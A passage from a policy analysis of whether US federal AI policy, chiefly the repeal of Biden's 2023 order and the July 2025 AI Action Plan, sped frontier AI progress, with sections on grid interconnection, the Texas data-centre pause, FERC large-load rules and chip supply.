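Frontier AI progress accelerated while the order was still in force. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but describes estimates from before 2023 as very uncertain. April 2024 was roughly three months after Commerce sent out its survey. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the length of task that a model can complete, which the research organisation METR tracks.

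They connect the change with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. The top score rose by less than 4 points in the more than ten months between the signing of the order and their release, then by almost 13 points in the last four months before the repeal. The average of 13.4 points a year therefore combines a slow period and a very fast one, both under the same order. Something other than federal reporting rules must explain the difference, and the new training method is the obvious candidate.

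Epoch's later analysis fits one straight line, rising 14 points a year, to the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. The same line covers the periods before and after the repeal, and it predicted a score of 165.3 for the day GPT-6 Astra came out, very close to the actual score. However, only two of the 13 models on the line, o1-mini and o1, came out before the repeal in January 2025, so a moderate change of pace at that point would be nearly impossible to see.

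A delayed effect is also hard to rule out. Developers had probably begun work on the models of early 2025 before Trump took office, so any benefit from the repeal might only appear later. The top score rose by 12.4 points in the first year after the repeal, and then at a rate of 17.7 points a year up to the release of GPT-6 Astra. The faster second rate could be evidence that the repeal helped, but it falls to about 12 points a year if the count stops a few days earlier. The large companies were also raising their capital expenditure by more than three-quarters in 2026, which could explain a faster pace even if the repeal had no effect.

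### Chinese developers as a comparison

A better test would compare American developers with similar ones that the order did not cover, most naturally Chinese developers, who had no duty to report to Commerce. When Biden signed the order, the best Chinese model in Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen-14B, was 13.6 points behind GPT-4. At the end of August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5.

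The American lead over Chinese AI models shrank after the repeal if measured from 19 January 2025, which counts against the administration, but grew if measured from 20 January, the day Trump revoked the order. On the 19th, the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, was 9.6 points behind o1. On the 20th, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which cut the gap to 3.0 points.

Chinese developers are a poor control group because they started far behind, and catching up is easier than leading. American export controls also limited the chips they could buy.

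### The claim that the order hampered American firms

The administration made this claim in January 2025 and again in June 2026, when it credited deregulation for much of the industry's growth. The industry did grow, but the timing is poor evidence for the claim because capability was already rising quickly before the repeal. The index can't rule out a small effect, though. Most likely, the repeal helped frontier developers very little because the order had barely burdened them.

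Other critics of the order raised objections that would apply even if it slowed no one. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose, since earlier presidents used it for concrete problems of supply and production. This could be legally correct, but a rule can be unlawful without burdening companies. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to using computing thresholds to decide who must report (Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). This objection concerns which companies the rule would cover, and it would apply equally to state laws with similar thresholds.

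The Biden administration's defence was no better tested. When it announced the reporting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) asserted that the United States "continues to foster innovation" with it. The rule might have fostered innovation indirectly, since one stated purpose was to help officials decide whether to stimulate the development of certain models, but the bureau never reached the point of trying this.

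The Trump administration has since brought back some of this work. The Congressional Research Service notes that certain tasks in the June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, although the new arrangements with developers are voluntary. According to Defense One (2026), an earlier outline asked for access to models 90 days before release instead of 30, but the White House abandoned it after companies complained of overregulation.

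The companies' complaint suggests they worry much more about delay than paperwork. Biden's reporting duties involved no delay, so their repeal is a poor guide to what a mandatory wait would do. If the best public model's score rises 14 points a year, a mandatory 90-day wait before every release would keep it about 3.5 points below where it would otherwise be. The yearly rise would stay the same unless lost revenue or lost experience with users also slowed work on the next model.

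## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Trump had ordered the plan in January, and it bears the names of Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), David Sacks and Marco Rubio. Repealing a rule can speed developers up only as much as the rule had slowed them down. The plan also covers things the government might build, buy or pay for, so its effect could in principle be much larger.

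### What the plan contains

White House officials promised more than 90 policy actions, according to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025). The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, counts 103 recommendations in its audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The White House grouped them under three pillars. The innovation pillar has 58, on subjects including regulation, open models, worker training and the government's own use of AI. The infrastructure pillar has 29, on building permits, the electricity grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The diplomacy and security pillar has 16, on exporting American AI, keeping advanced chips from rivals and testing frontier models for dangers to national security. One recommendation, on building evaluations for national security, appears twice in identical words.

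None of the plan's 103 recommendations would impose a duty on a frontier developer except as a condition of selling to the government, and none comes with a budget. The law firm McDermott's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025) calls the plan's contents "nonbinding policy goals". A recommendation has no effect outside government until an agency acts on it under its existing powers, or Congress changes the law or provides money.

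The White House wanted to turn the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that gives academic researchers computing time and data, into a lasting programme. The National Science Foundation can keep the pilot going on its own, but a later administration could close it. Jay Obernolte told a House hearing in January 2026 that he has a bill to write NAIRR into law, according to the transcript in Lima-Strong (2026), *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*.

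Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out, which do bind federal agencies. The government's own website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists them with the later AI orders:

- The order on data-centre permits directs agencies to speed up reviews and open federal land. It also directs the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants and tax incentives to qualifying projects, including data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).
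- The order on exports sets up a programme in which groups of companies propose packages of American hardware, models and software for foreign buyers. The government gives the proposals it selects priority and access to loans, guarantees and risk insurance, as the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains.
- The order on "woke AI" concerns the models that agencies buy.

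The additionality of all this varies a great deal from one recommendation to the next.

### What companies would do anyway

The White House wants American companies to build the best models, but the plan contains very little to help them. The part on advancing the science of AI has a single recommendation, to prioritise research into new approaches. A breakthrough from public research could matter a lot, but companies already pay to train frontier models themselves.

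The plan gives more attention to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The White House argues that they let new firms avoid dependence on one supplier, let hospitals and agencies keep sensitive data in-house, and let academics run rigorous experiments. Four of the plan's five recommendations on open models concern researchers' access to compute and federal research strategy. The other asks the Commerce Department to bring people together to promote open models among small businesses. None would pay or ask companies to release models, and the plan leaves that decision "fundamentally up to the developer".

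Companies will therefore continue to decide whether to release open models for business reasons. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's Amodei considers open models inherently unsafe, and Nvidia has led other companies in forming an alliance to defend them. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to whoever runs them.

The proposal for a better compute market is more original. Large cloud companies often insist on long contracts that a university or a new firm cannot afford. The White House wanted a market more like those for commodities, where a buyer can pay for oil today (a spot market) or fix a price for delivery in six months (a forward market). No such federal market existed by August 2026. That month Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to create platforms for financing compute, which suggests that private firms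 will build some of this infrastructure without government help. But these platforms would mainly raise money for people who own chips. A laboratory that wants to rent a thousand chips for three weeks would still need a seller willing to deal in small quantities, so I don't think the private sector has supplied a spot market yet.

The White House says the bottleneck for AI is slow adoption by large, established organisations and "not necessarily the availability of models, tools, or applications". That is close to agreeing that frontier AI development does not need government help. AI companies already have a strong incentive to find customers, so a federal effort to create a "try-first" culture seems unlikely to add much to their own sales efforts.

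The exception is where a regulator controls whether a product can be sold. The plan proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI tools under the supervision of agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration. A hospital cannot exempt itself from medical-device rules, so a sandbox could allow uses that would not otherwise happen. In March 2026 the administration was still asking Congress to expand regulatory sandboxes.

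### What only government can do

Only the government can lease out federal land. The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites for data centres in April 2025, three months before the plan. It later selected four for a first round, and its nuclear security agency chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease in South Carolina for a data centre with its own power supply. The parties still have to agree the lease and obtain permits and security approvals. If the data centre opens, the federal lease will have added capacity only if the developer could not have found an equally good private site at about the same time. The plan itself would deserve even less credit, since the department had already started.

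An expansion by the data-centre company QTS in Richmond became the first data-centre project in FAST-41, a federal scheme that coordinates permits for large projects, and a campus in Ohio followed. The audit found no evidence yet that either project will get its permits sooner. How much federal permits delay data centres depends on what else can hold up a project, above all electricity.

The loans and grants in the permitting order differ because private lenders can also finance data centres. Very large companies, or builders with contracts from them, build most projects above 100 megawatts. If they would build anyway, the money has the same weakness as the subsidy for ten data centres in the earlier example. It could make more difference to a builder that lenders have turned away, and there may be more such builders since the November sell-off.

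The government has also bought shares in technology companies. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained at the January hearing that it owned nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and called this "socialism" from an administration that preaches free markets. She is right that it fits badly with the plan's talk of getting government out of the way. But buying shares has one advantage over giving a grant, which is that taxpayers own part of the company even if it would have invested without the money.

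Agencies have gone furthest in buying AI for themselves. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, has negotiated access to commercial models and built a shared purchasing system. No company could have spread AI through the government this way alone. The quality of this adoption is harder to judge because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. New firms benefit least, since winning a federal contract can take them twice as long as the time between their funding rounds, and they may run out of money first.

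The export promotion program had attracted 78 applications by 27 August 2026, but the Commerce Department had not named a winning package and no lender had publicly committed money to one. The program would increase American sales only in countries that would otherwise buy Chinese systems or none. A Gulf state that already planned to buy American chips, for example, would buy the same chips with cheaper credit.

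Export controls can lengthen the American lead by slowing Chinese developers, even if American developers get no faster, but they also reduce American chipmakers' sales. The plan proposes new controls on the components of chipmaking machines and ways to verify where advanced chips are. The Wilson Center found no major revision of Biden's chip controls by August, but the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote computing in November.

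### What markets undersupply

Some research is worth doing but unprofitable for any one company. Suppose a $5 million test would reveal a dangerous flaw common to many models, saving the industry and its customers $20 million. If the developer that paid for the test would receive only $2 million of those savings, it would not fund the test. In such cases, a modest amount of public money can pay for valuable research that would not otherwise happen.

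Evaluation is the clearest case of government doing work that companies might not do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to assess the hacking ability of Kimi K3. American developers have little reason to pay for careful public reports on their Chinese rivals, and buyers might not trust reports that the developers had paid for. How agencies use the findings is not public.

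CAISI grew out of an institute that the Biden administration set up, so evaluation would probably have continued in some form without the plan. About a quarter of the plan's 103 recommendations name CAISI or NIST. The Trump administration nevertheless proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million for fiscal 2026, a cut that a compromise spending bill would have rejected, according to CQ-Roll Call (2026).

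It is less clear whether interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs government support. Developers have their own reasons to fund it, since a company that can explain a model's mistakes can fix them, but they have less reason to publish the results. The White House recommended a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), arguing that commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. The first benefit of a successful programme would therefore be wider use of AI in defence.

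Sharing scientific data would cost little. Under the plan, agencies would require federally funded researchers to disclose the non-sensitive data that AI models use in their work, and would give credit to grant applicants who had released good data before. Trump extended this in November 2025 with the Genesis Mission, which combines federal scientific data with government supercomputers. In testimony to the House, Kratsios (2026) called it the largest federal scientific effort since Apollo and said its goal was to double the output of American research in a decade. No company could do this alone, because the government holds much of the data.

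NAIRR has the most concrete results. It has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, using resources from 13 agencies and 28 private contributors. Few of these teams could have bought comparable computing time, so much of their work probably would not have happened without the program, though the gain is in how many researchers have access. The National Science Foundation has also put $380 million into a network of automated laboratories that scientists can run remotely. That is a large sum for university science, but it equals only about four hours of capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

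NAIRR also complicates the administration's account of Biden's policies, because Biden's 2023 order directed the National Science Foundation to launch the pilot.

### Neutrality rules

Other recommendations have no clear effect on the pace of innovation. The White House wants agencies to buy language models only from developers that keep them objective and "free from top-down ideological bias". Developers would have to write some documentation and perhaps maintain a separate configuration for government customers. This work could grow if officials disagreed about what counts as bias, since developers would then have to guess. I don't see how the rule would make models more capable.

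The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Kratsios defended this at the hearing as a way to take politics out of a scientific agency. The guide is voluntary, so companies that found the references unhelpful could already ignore them.

### How much red tape there was

The plan begins with deregulation, the part most relevant to the argument that there were few barriers to remove. In July 2025 hardly any federal rules applied specifically to frontier models. After Biden's order was revoked, the main exception was the export control on model weights, which the plan does not mention. Even the White House was objecting to future rules when it wrote that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

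So officials went looking for other rules. In September 2025 OSTP asked the public which federal regulations were holding AI back. OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts the possible barriers into five types:

- rules that assume a human is doing the work, which agencies could often waive
- laws that cannot accommodate AI without a change by Congress
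- rules whose application to AI is unclear
- rules that target AI directly
- weaknesses inside organisations, such as untrained staff

A frontier-specific law could belong only to the category of rules that target AI directly. OSTP's example from that category is guidance that stops federal employees from using AI on their work computers. Its other examples include medical-device rules written for products that rarely change and safety standards written for human drivers. These could seriously delay an AI diagnostic tool or a self-driving lorry, but they do not stop anyone from training a better model.

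The replies disagreed in predictable ways. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, blamed "legacy rules" that predate modern AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) stressed that technology-neutral laws already deal with most harms from AI, which is a better argument against adding rules than for repealing them. The privacy group EPIC rejected the premise in its *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, describing existing laws as necessary protection for people affected by AI.

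Eleven months after OSTP's request, the Wilson Center's audit describes the review as under way and names no federal rule that the review had removed. It instead lists the administration's legal campaign against state AI laws.

The plan itself put pressure on states by letting agencies weigh a state's AI rules when awarding funds. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this a lever against state regulation. It would speed up innovation only if the state valued the money more than its law and repealed the law, the law had been slowing companies down, and those companies responded by investing more.

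Each step is doubtful. The threat falls on the state and its universities, while the benefit of repeal would go to companies that may not be based there. A developer choosing a site for a data centre considers power, land and taxes, and a grant to a local university is unlikely to affect the decision. The threat was also vague. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Construction Dive that his group had no details of how agencies would attach the conditions. California and New York enacted their frontier AI laws after the plan was published.

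At the hearing, Kratsios made a better case against state laws, arguing that a patchwork of 50 sets of rules favours "deep-pocketed" technology companies because small firms cannot afford to comply with them all. If so, removing state laws would help new entrants most and frontier developers least. That would be a reason to expect innovation from a wider range of companies, but not faster progress at the frontier.

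### What agencies had carried out

According to the Wilson Center, by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed seven of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and was working on nine. The center's auditors could not verify progress on the other 33 from public records, though some of that work may be secret. Completing or partly carrying out 59% of the recommendations in 13 months is respectable for a government plan of this breadth.

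However, the count is generous in treating a recommendation as complete once an agency has produced the document, programme or purchasing system it called for, whatever happened afterwards. Most of the evidence consists of guidance, requests for information, grant announcements and site selections. The auditors found no completed data centres, delivered megawatts or shorter permit waits that they could attribute to the plan. Kratsios had told the House in January that efforts to cut red tape and support construction were already "enormously successful".

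Progress was slowest where an agency needed someone else's cooperation. The Labor Department could publish a framework for AI literacy and announce about $50 million in retraining grants on its own. But the scheme for synthetic DNA companies to warn each other about suspicious customers depended on those companies taking part, and nobody had set it up yet. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* predicts that attention in the plan's second year will shift from launching programmes to measuring results.

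The plan therefore cannot explain much of the investment and progress in models up to the end of 2026, most of which came from companies that were not waiting for any of these programmes. This does not prove that the plan failed, since a data centre on federal land could hardly have opened within a year.

### Whether the plan reassures investors

The best defence of the plan is that it could encourage investment even before any agency carries it out. Investors in data centres commit money for years, and they may hold back if they fear that a new rule will make the investment worthless. A president who publicly commits his government to AI could reduce that fear on the day he announces the plan.

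A hypothetical company is deciding whether to build a data centre. If it builds now, it will gain $200 million if no strict federal rule arrives and lose $300 million if one does. If it waits a year to find out, it avoids the loss, but rivals sign up some of its customers and its gain falls to $100 million. The table shows the average result of each choice.

| Chance of a strict rule | Build now | Wait a year |
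|---|---|---|
| 30% | $50 million | $70 million |
| 10% | $150 million | $90 million |

The company does better by building if the chance is below 25% and by waiting if it is higher. If the plan convinces the company that the chance has dropped from 30% to 10%, it adds a data centre at little public cost. If the plan lowers the chance from 10% to 5%, it adds nothing, because the company was already building.

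By July 2025 investors probably had little fear of strict federal AI rules. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI six months earlier, and Congress was not close to passing a law regulating frontier AI. Companies also had a firmer commitment than the plan itself, because a law enacted 19 days before the plan's release had made full expensing permanent.

The administration's later conduct gives a rough test of how sensitive investors are to policy signals. In May 2026 officials considered requiring government clearance for frontier models, and in June the administration temporarily used export controls to restrict access to an Anthropic model. The four large cloud companies still raised their combined spending plans between January and July. Without these actions they might have raised them more, and strong demand could have hidden a moderate effect. But it is hard to argue that a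 friendly document in 2025 greatly increased investment when unfriendly actions in 2026 did not visibly reduce it.

A policy signal also has to last. Kratsios told the House that companies need "regulatory clarity and certainty", which he said Congress and the executive must provide together. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a letter to the same subcommittee, raised the question of what Congress must do to give the plan a lasting basis in statute. Obernolte similarly said of CAISI that it was unhealthy for every new administration to start its own version of an agency whose work needs continuity.

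Continuity now looks less likely. After the White House accord in September, the law firm Crowell & Moring noted that the administration had apparently gone "in the other direction" from its closer scrutiny of frontier models in June. A new interagency body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027, when Democrats will control Congress. In an NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Incoming committee chairs have promised investigations, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new year and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

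Reassurance about future policy may have little effect on investment in data centres, because their owners expect to earn the money back fairly quickly. A power station takes years to build and decades to pay for itself, so its investors have more to gain from stable policy. But they are also less able to rely on a plan that the next president could drop in January 2029.

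## Electricity, building permits and chips

A data centre needs electricity, building permits and chips, and a company that can pay for all three may still have to wait for them. Power stations, for example, take years to build. Public bodies control part of each delay. Regulators set the rules for joining the grid, state agencies issue environmental permits, and the Commerce Department decides which foreign buyers can compete with American ones for chips. If a government plan can remove any large obstacle to AI innovation, it is probably one of these delays.

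### How a data centre joins the grid

OpenAI and its partners are building a campus called Stargate in Abilene, Texas, to train new models. It will draw up to 1.2 gigawatts, as much as 313,000 typical American family homes, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A customer that size could overload the power lines around it, so it has to go through a process called interconnection, which works in roughly the same way on every large American grid:

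1. The developer sends a request to the grid operator, the organisation that balances supply and demand across a region, and joins a queue.
2. The operator simulates the grid at its busiest with the new site attached, and estimates the cost of any upgrades to lines and substations.
3. The developer decides whether to pay for the upgrades. If so, it signs an interconnection agreement.
4. The local utility builds the upgrades and connects the site.

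Power plants go through the same steps in a separate queue, and there is better data on their waits. The median plant that signed an agreement in 2023 had applied 34 months earlier. The median wait for a connection rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centres may wait less time, but they also depend on new plants to supply them.

Much of the delay comes from the rules of the queue. A request costs very little and operators study requests in order of arrival, so developers ask for several sites and abandon most of them. Since 2000 they have withdrawn 72% of their requests. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo studies of other projects. For example, project A might need a new $100 million substation, and the operator might study project B assuming the substation will exist. If A withdraws, the operator has to study B again, and B may have to pay for the substation.

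State utility commissions and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, set the rules of the queue for grid connections, and no company can change them by spending more. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast lane, so that developers with the most valuable and certain projects go first. Unlike a subsidy, this could add data centres at almost no public cost.

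Another possible reform would use the spare capacity that grids have for most of the year. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% (about 22 hours at full power) by partly shutting down when demand is highest, the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. Ostrovsky (2026) gives this estimate in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an article for Epoch AI, but cautions that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

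### Generating power on site

A company can avoid the queue by building its own power plant next to the data centre, which is called behind-the-meter generation. When Elon Musk's xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. Instead of waiting, xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days this way.

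Grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable than power generated on site, but a rough calculation shows why companies are willing to do without it. Stargate will cost well over $40 billion for 1.2 gigawatts, or more than $33 billion per gigawatt. If a company spends $33 billion on a one-gigawatt site whose equipment lasts five years, each idle month wastes about $550 million. At $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity for the site at full power costs about $526 million a year. On-site power at twice the price would add that much again each year, or $2.6 billion over five years. The company would therefore lose less by paying double for electricity for the life of the equipment than by waiting five months for the grid.

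Smaller projects also have an incentive to avoid delays. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* cites an estimate that a 60-megawatt AI facility would earn a 17.1% annual return if it opened on time, 12.6% if it opened three months late and 8.8% if six months late.

Companies now use on-site generation as more than a stopgap. SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that covers the chip and data-centre industries, reports that Microsoft signed up for more than 5 gigawatts of it in part of 2026, and that Google, long reluctant to burn gas on site, is installing 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines in Armstrong County, Texas. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast in *US Grid Constraints* that such plants will power more than half of each year's new data centres by 2028. They also work for SemiAnalysis, which sells an energy model to investors in this market, so the forecast needs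 some caution.

Bypassing the grid has limits. Chevron has agreed to supply Microsoft with 2.67 gigawatts from a gas plant in west Texas, but expects to deliver the first power only in 2028 (Kern 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). Gas turbines also pollute. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's turbines. A company that avoids the grid regulator therefore still needs a state air permit and the tolerance of its neighbours.

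### The Texas pause

Texas had the fastest-growing data-centre market in the country in 2026. By August, large users had asked to draw 474 gigawatts from the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of that was for data centres. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told regulators to audit every data-centre project and stop connecting new ones until they had finished, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). The audit covers water, power, noise, ownership and public funding. Less than a year earlier, Abbott had called Texas the epicentre of AI in the United States.

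ERCOT postponed its first group study of large users, known as Batch Zero. It also stopped approving power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. This delayed most projects indefinitely.

The 474 gigawatts greatly overstate what companies would build. In October 2025 data centres had asked ERCOT for 143.5 gigawatts, so the queue roughly tripled in ten months. The chairman of the Texas utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." In September ERCOT made a provisional sorting of the projects, which National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports:

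| ERCOT's category | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Base load (top tier) | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

The three groups add up to slightly more than the August queue, but ERCOT still excluded about three-fifths of the power it sorted. The top tier alone would need power equal to about 70% of the state's record demand.

Texas had already started making speculative requests more expensive. A 2025 law requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of their grid upgrades, disclose duplicate requests and accept being cut off in an emergency. To enter Batch Zero, most applicants had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a one-gigawatt site that is $50 million, which is a large sum for a speculator but very small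 compared with the $33 billion such a site might cost.

The August pause probably did not cover projects in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or those that would rely entirely on their own power (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification*, 2026). On 21 September Abbott made on-site generation harder too by ordering the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres during the audit.

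The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, after ERCOT finished gathering information but before it reported its findings. The first permit apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on grid connections appears to continue, as there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and the utility commission will discuss them on 17 December. If the commission ended the pause that day, it would have lasted four and a half months.

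It might soon return in another form, because Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the Texas governorship in November, has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office in January. The audit may give her little public evidence. Companies behind 95% of the projects answered ERCOT's questions, but by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to let it publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

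The pause has not visibly slowed frontier developers so far. At Abilene, six of Stargate's eight buildings were ready by September, and Epoch AI estimates that the other two came online around 1 November, in the middle of the pause. This is weak evidence that the pause was harmless, because the pause mainly affected projects that were not yet ready to connect. Their delay would show in 2027 or 2028.

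Texas was also subsidising data centres while withholding grid connections from them. It gives developers more than $1 billion a year in tax breaks, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. The largest companies needed those connections much more than the money.

### Moratoria elsewhere

New York began a year-long halt on similar data centre projects in July. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline shown beside DCD's article *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

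Electricity bills are one reason for the opposition. In 2025, suppliers in PJM, the largest American grid operator, which covers an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, paid $14.7 billion at auction to secure future generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. An independent monitor found that data centres caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states by early 2026. But Ostrovsky notes that retail prices rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025 in several states with many data centres, so data centres don't always make electricity more expensive.

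A few scattered moratoria on data centres would mostly move construction elsewhere, but many at once would reduce the total built. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that advisers to the Energy Department warned that some companies are already considering sites abroad because of the wait for power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that American projects still move faster than those in most countries, but it considers this lead fragile.

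### Federal rules for large users

The federal government has tried to speed up grid connections, but it can do little about the Texas pause because ERCOT's grid lies within the state and is largely outside FERC's authority. Elsewhere, states still control much of what happens when a customer connects.

In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to consider rules for connecting any user above 20 megawatts to interstate transmission lines. According to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026), FERC told PJM in December to create three new services for data centres that are built beside a power plant and willing to limit how much they take from the grid. For example, a 500-megawatt data centre beside a 400-megawatt plant might agree to draw no more than 100 megawatts from the grid, so that the grid operator need not prepare to supply all 500.

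On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered every regional grid operator under its authority to show that its rules could handle large electricity users or to propose new ones (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load*, 2026). This was less than the administration had wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

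PJM planned to cut off large users during shortages if they had not brought matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On 16 November the grid operators filed new proposals. PJM now wants to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

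A one-year review would be an improvement if PJM could keep to it. But more than a year after the Energy Department's request, federal regulators were still considering proposals, and there was no measured reduction in waiting times. The Wilson Center's August audit found no delivered power or shorter waits from the 2025 order on data-centre permits and the leasing of federal land either.

### Whether power is the binding constraint

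*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that his company would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang predicted that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". Both executives have an interest in faster approvals, but they may still be right.

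Epoch AI disagrees about how much this matters. *AI energy use*, a list of its work on the subject, describes a December 2025 article as explaining "why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". Ostrovsky says American supply will "probably" keep up with demand, because energy costs little compared with chips and an operator that can pay for chips can usually pay for power. The open question is therefore whether companies can buy power quickly, since their ability to pay is not in dispute.

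Many data centre projects are behind schedule. According to TechSpot, the research firm Sightline Climate found that at least 16 gigawatts of data centre capacity was due to open in 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so most of the rest would be late. The main causes were shortages of electrical equipment and power. The year before, developers delayed 26% of announced capacity and pushed back the opening of another 10%. In October, Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion after suppliers delivered capacity late.

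But developers announce more projects than they expect to build. Requests to connect large users to the grid total nine times the demand that McKinsey's *Powering AI* projects for 2030 in one scenario, and the contracted and most certain projects alone total about twice the projected demand. Construction can therefore fall behind announced plans and still grow very fast. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

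A constant delay would not change these growth rates. If every data centre opened three months late, the largest one on any given day would be about 19% smaller than planned, but the size of the largest would still double every ten months, or grow 2.3 times a year. If the delay instead grew by three months every year, the size of the largest would grow only about 1.9 times a year, because each year would bring just nine months of planned growth.

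The effect on the best models is harder to calculate, because a developer short of compute can choose what to cut. It could serve fewer customers to keep training on schedule, or delay training to keep serving customers. Companies can also train one model across several linked data centres, which makes a delay at any one site less damaging.

Power therefore seems to delay many data centres without stopping the total from growing quickly. Better rules could still save months at a site, and possibly years for a builder that cannot afford its own power plant. States and regulators set most of these rules, so a White House plan can change them only indirectly.

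### Why chips are scarce

Faster grid connections would add little without chips to put in the data centers. Making an AI chip such as Nvidia's takes three main steps. A factory, usually owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, prints the processors on discs of silicon. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory, in which memory chips are stacked so that data can move in and out very quickly. A packaging plant then joins the processor and several stacks of memory on a shared base with thousands of tiny connections.

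A processor running an AI model constantly reads the model's weights from memory, and it sits idle if they arrive too slowly. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It is hard to make because one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack. Advanced packaging is also difficult, and TSMC does much of it. New plants for either take years to build and equip.

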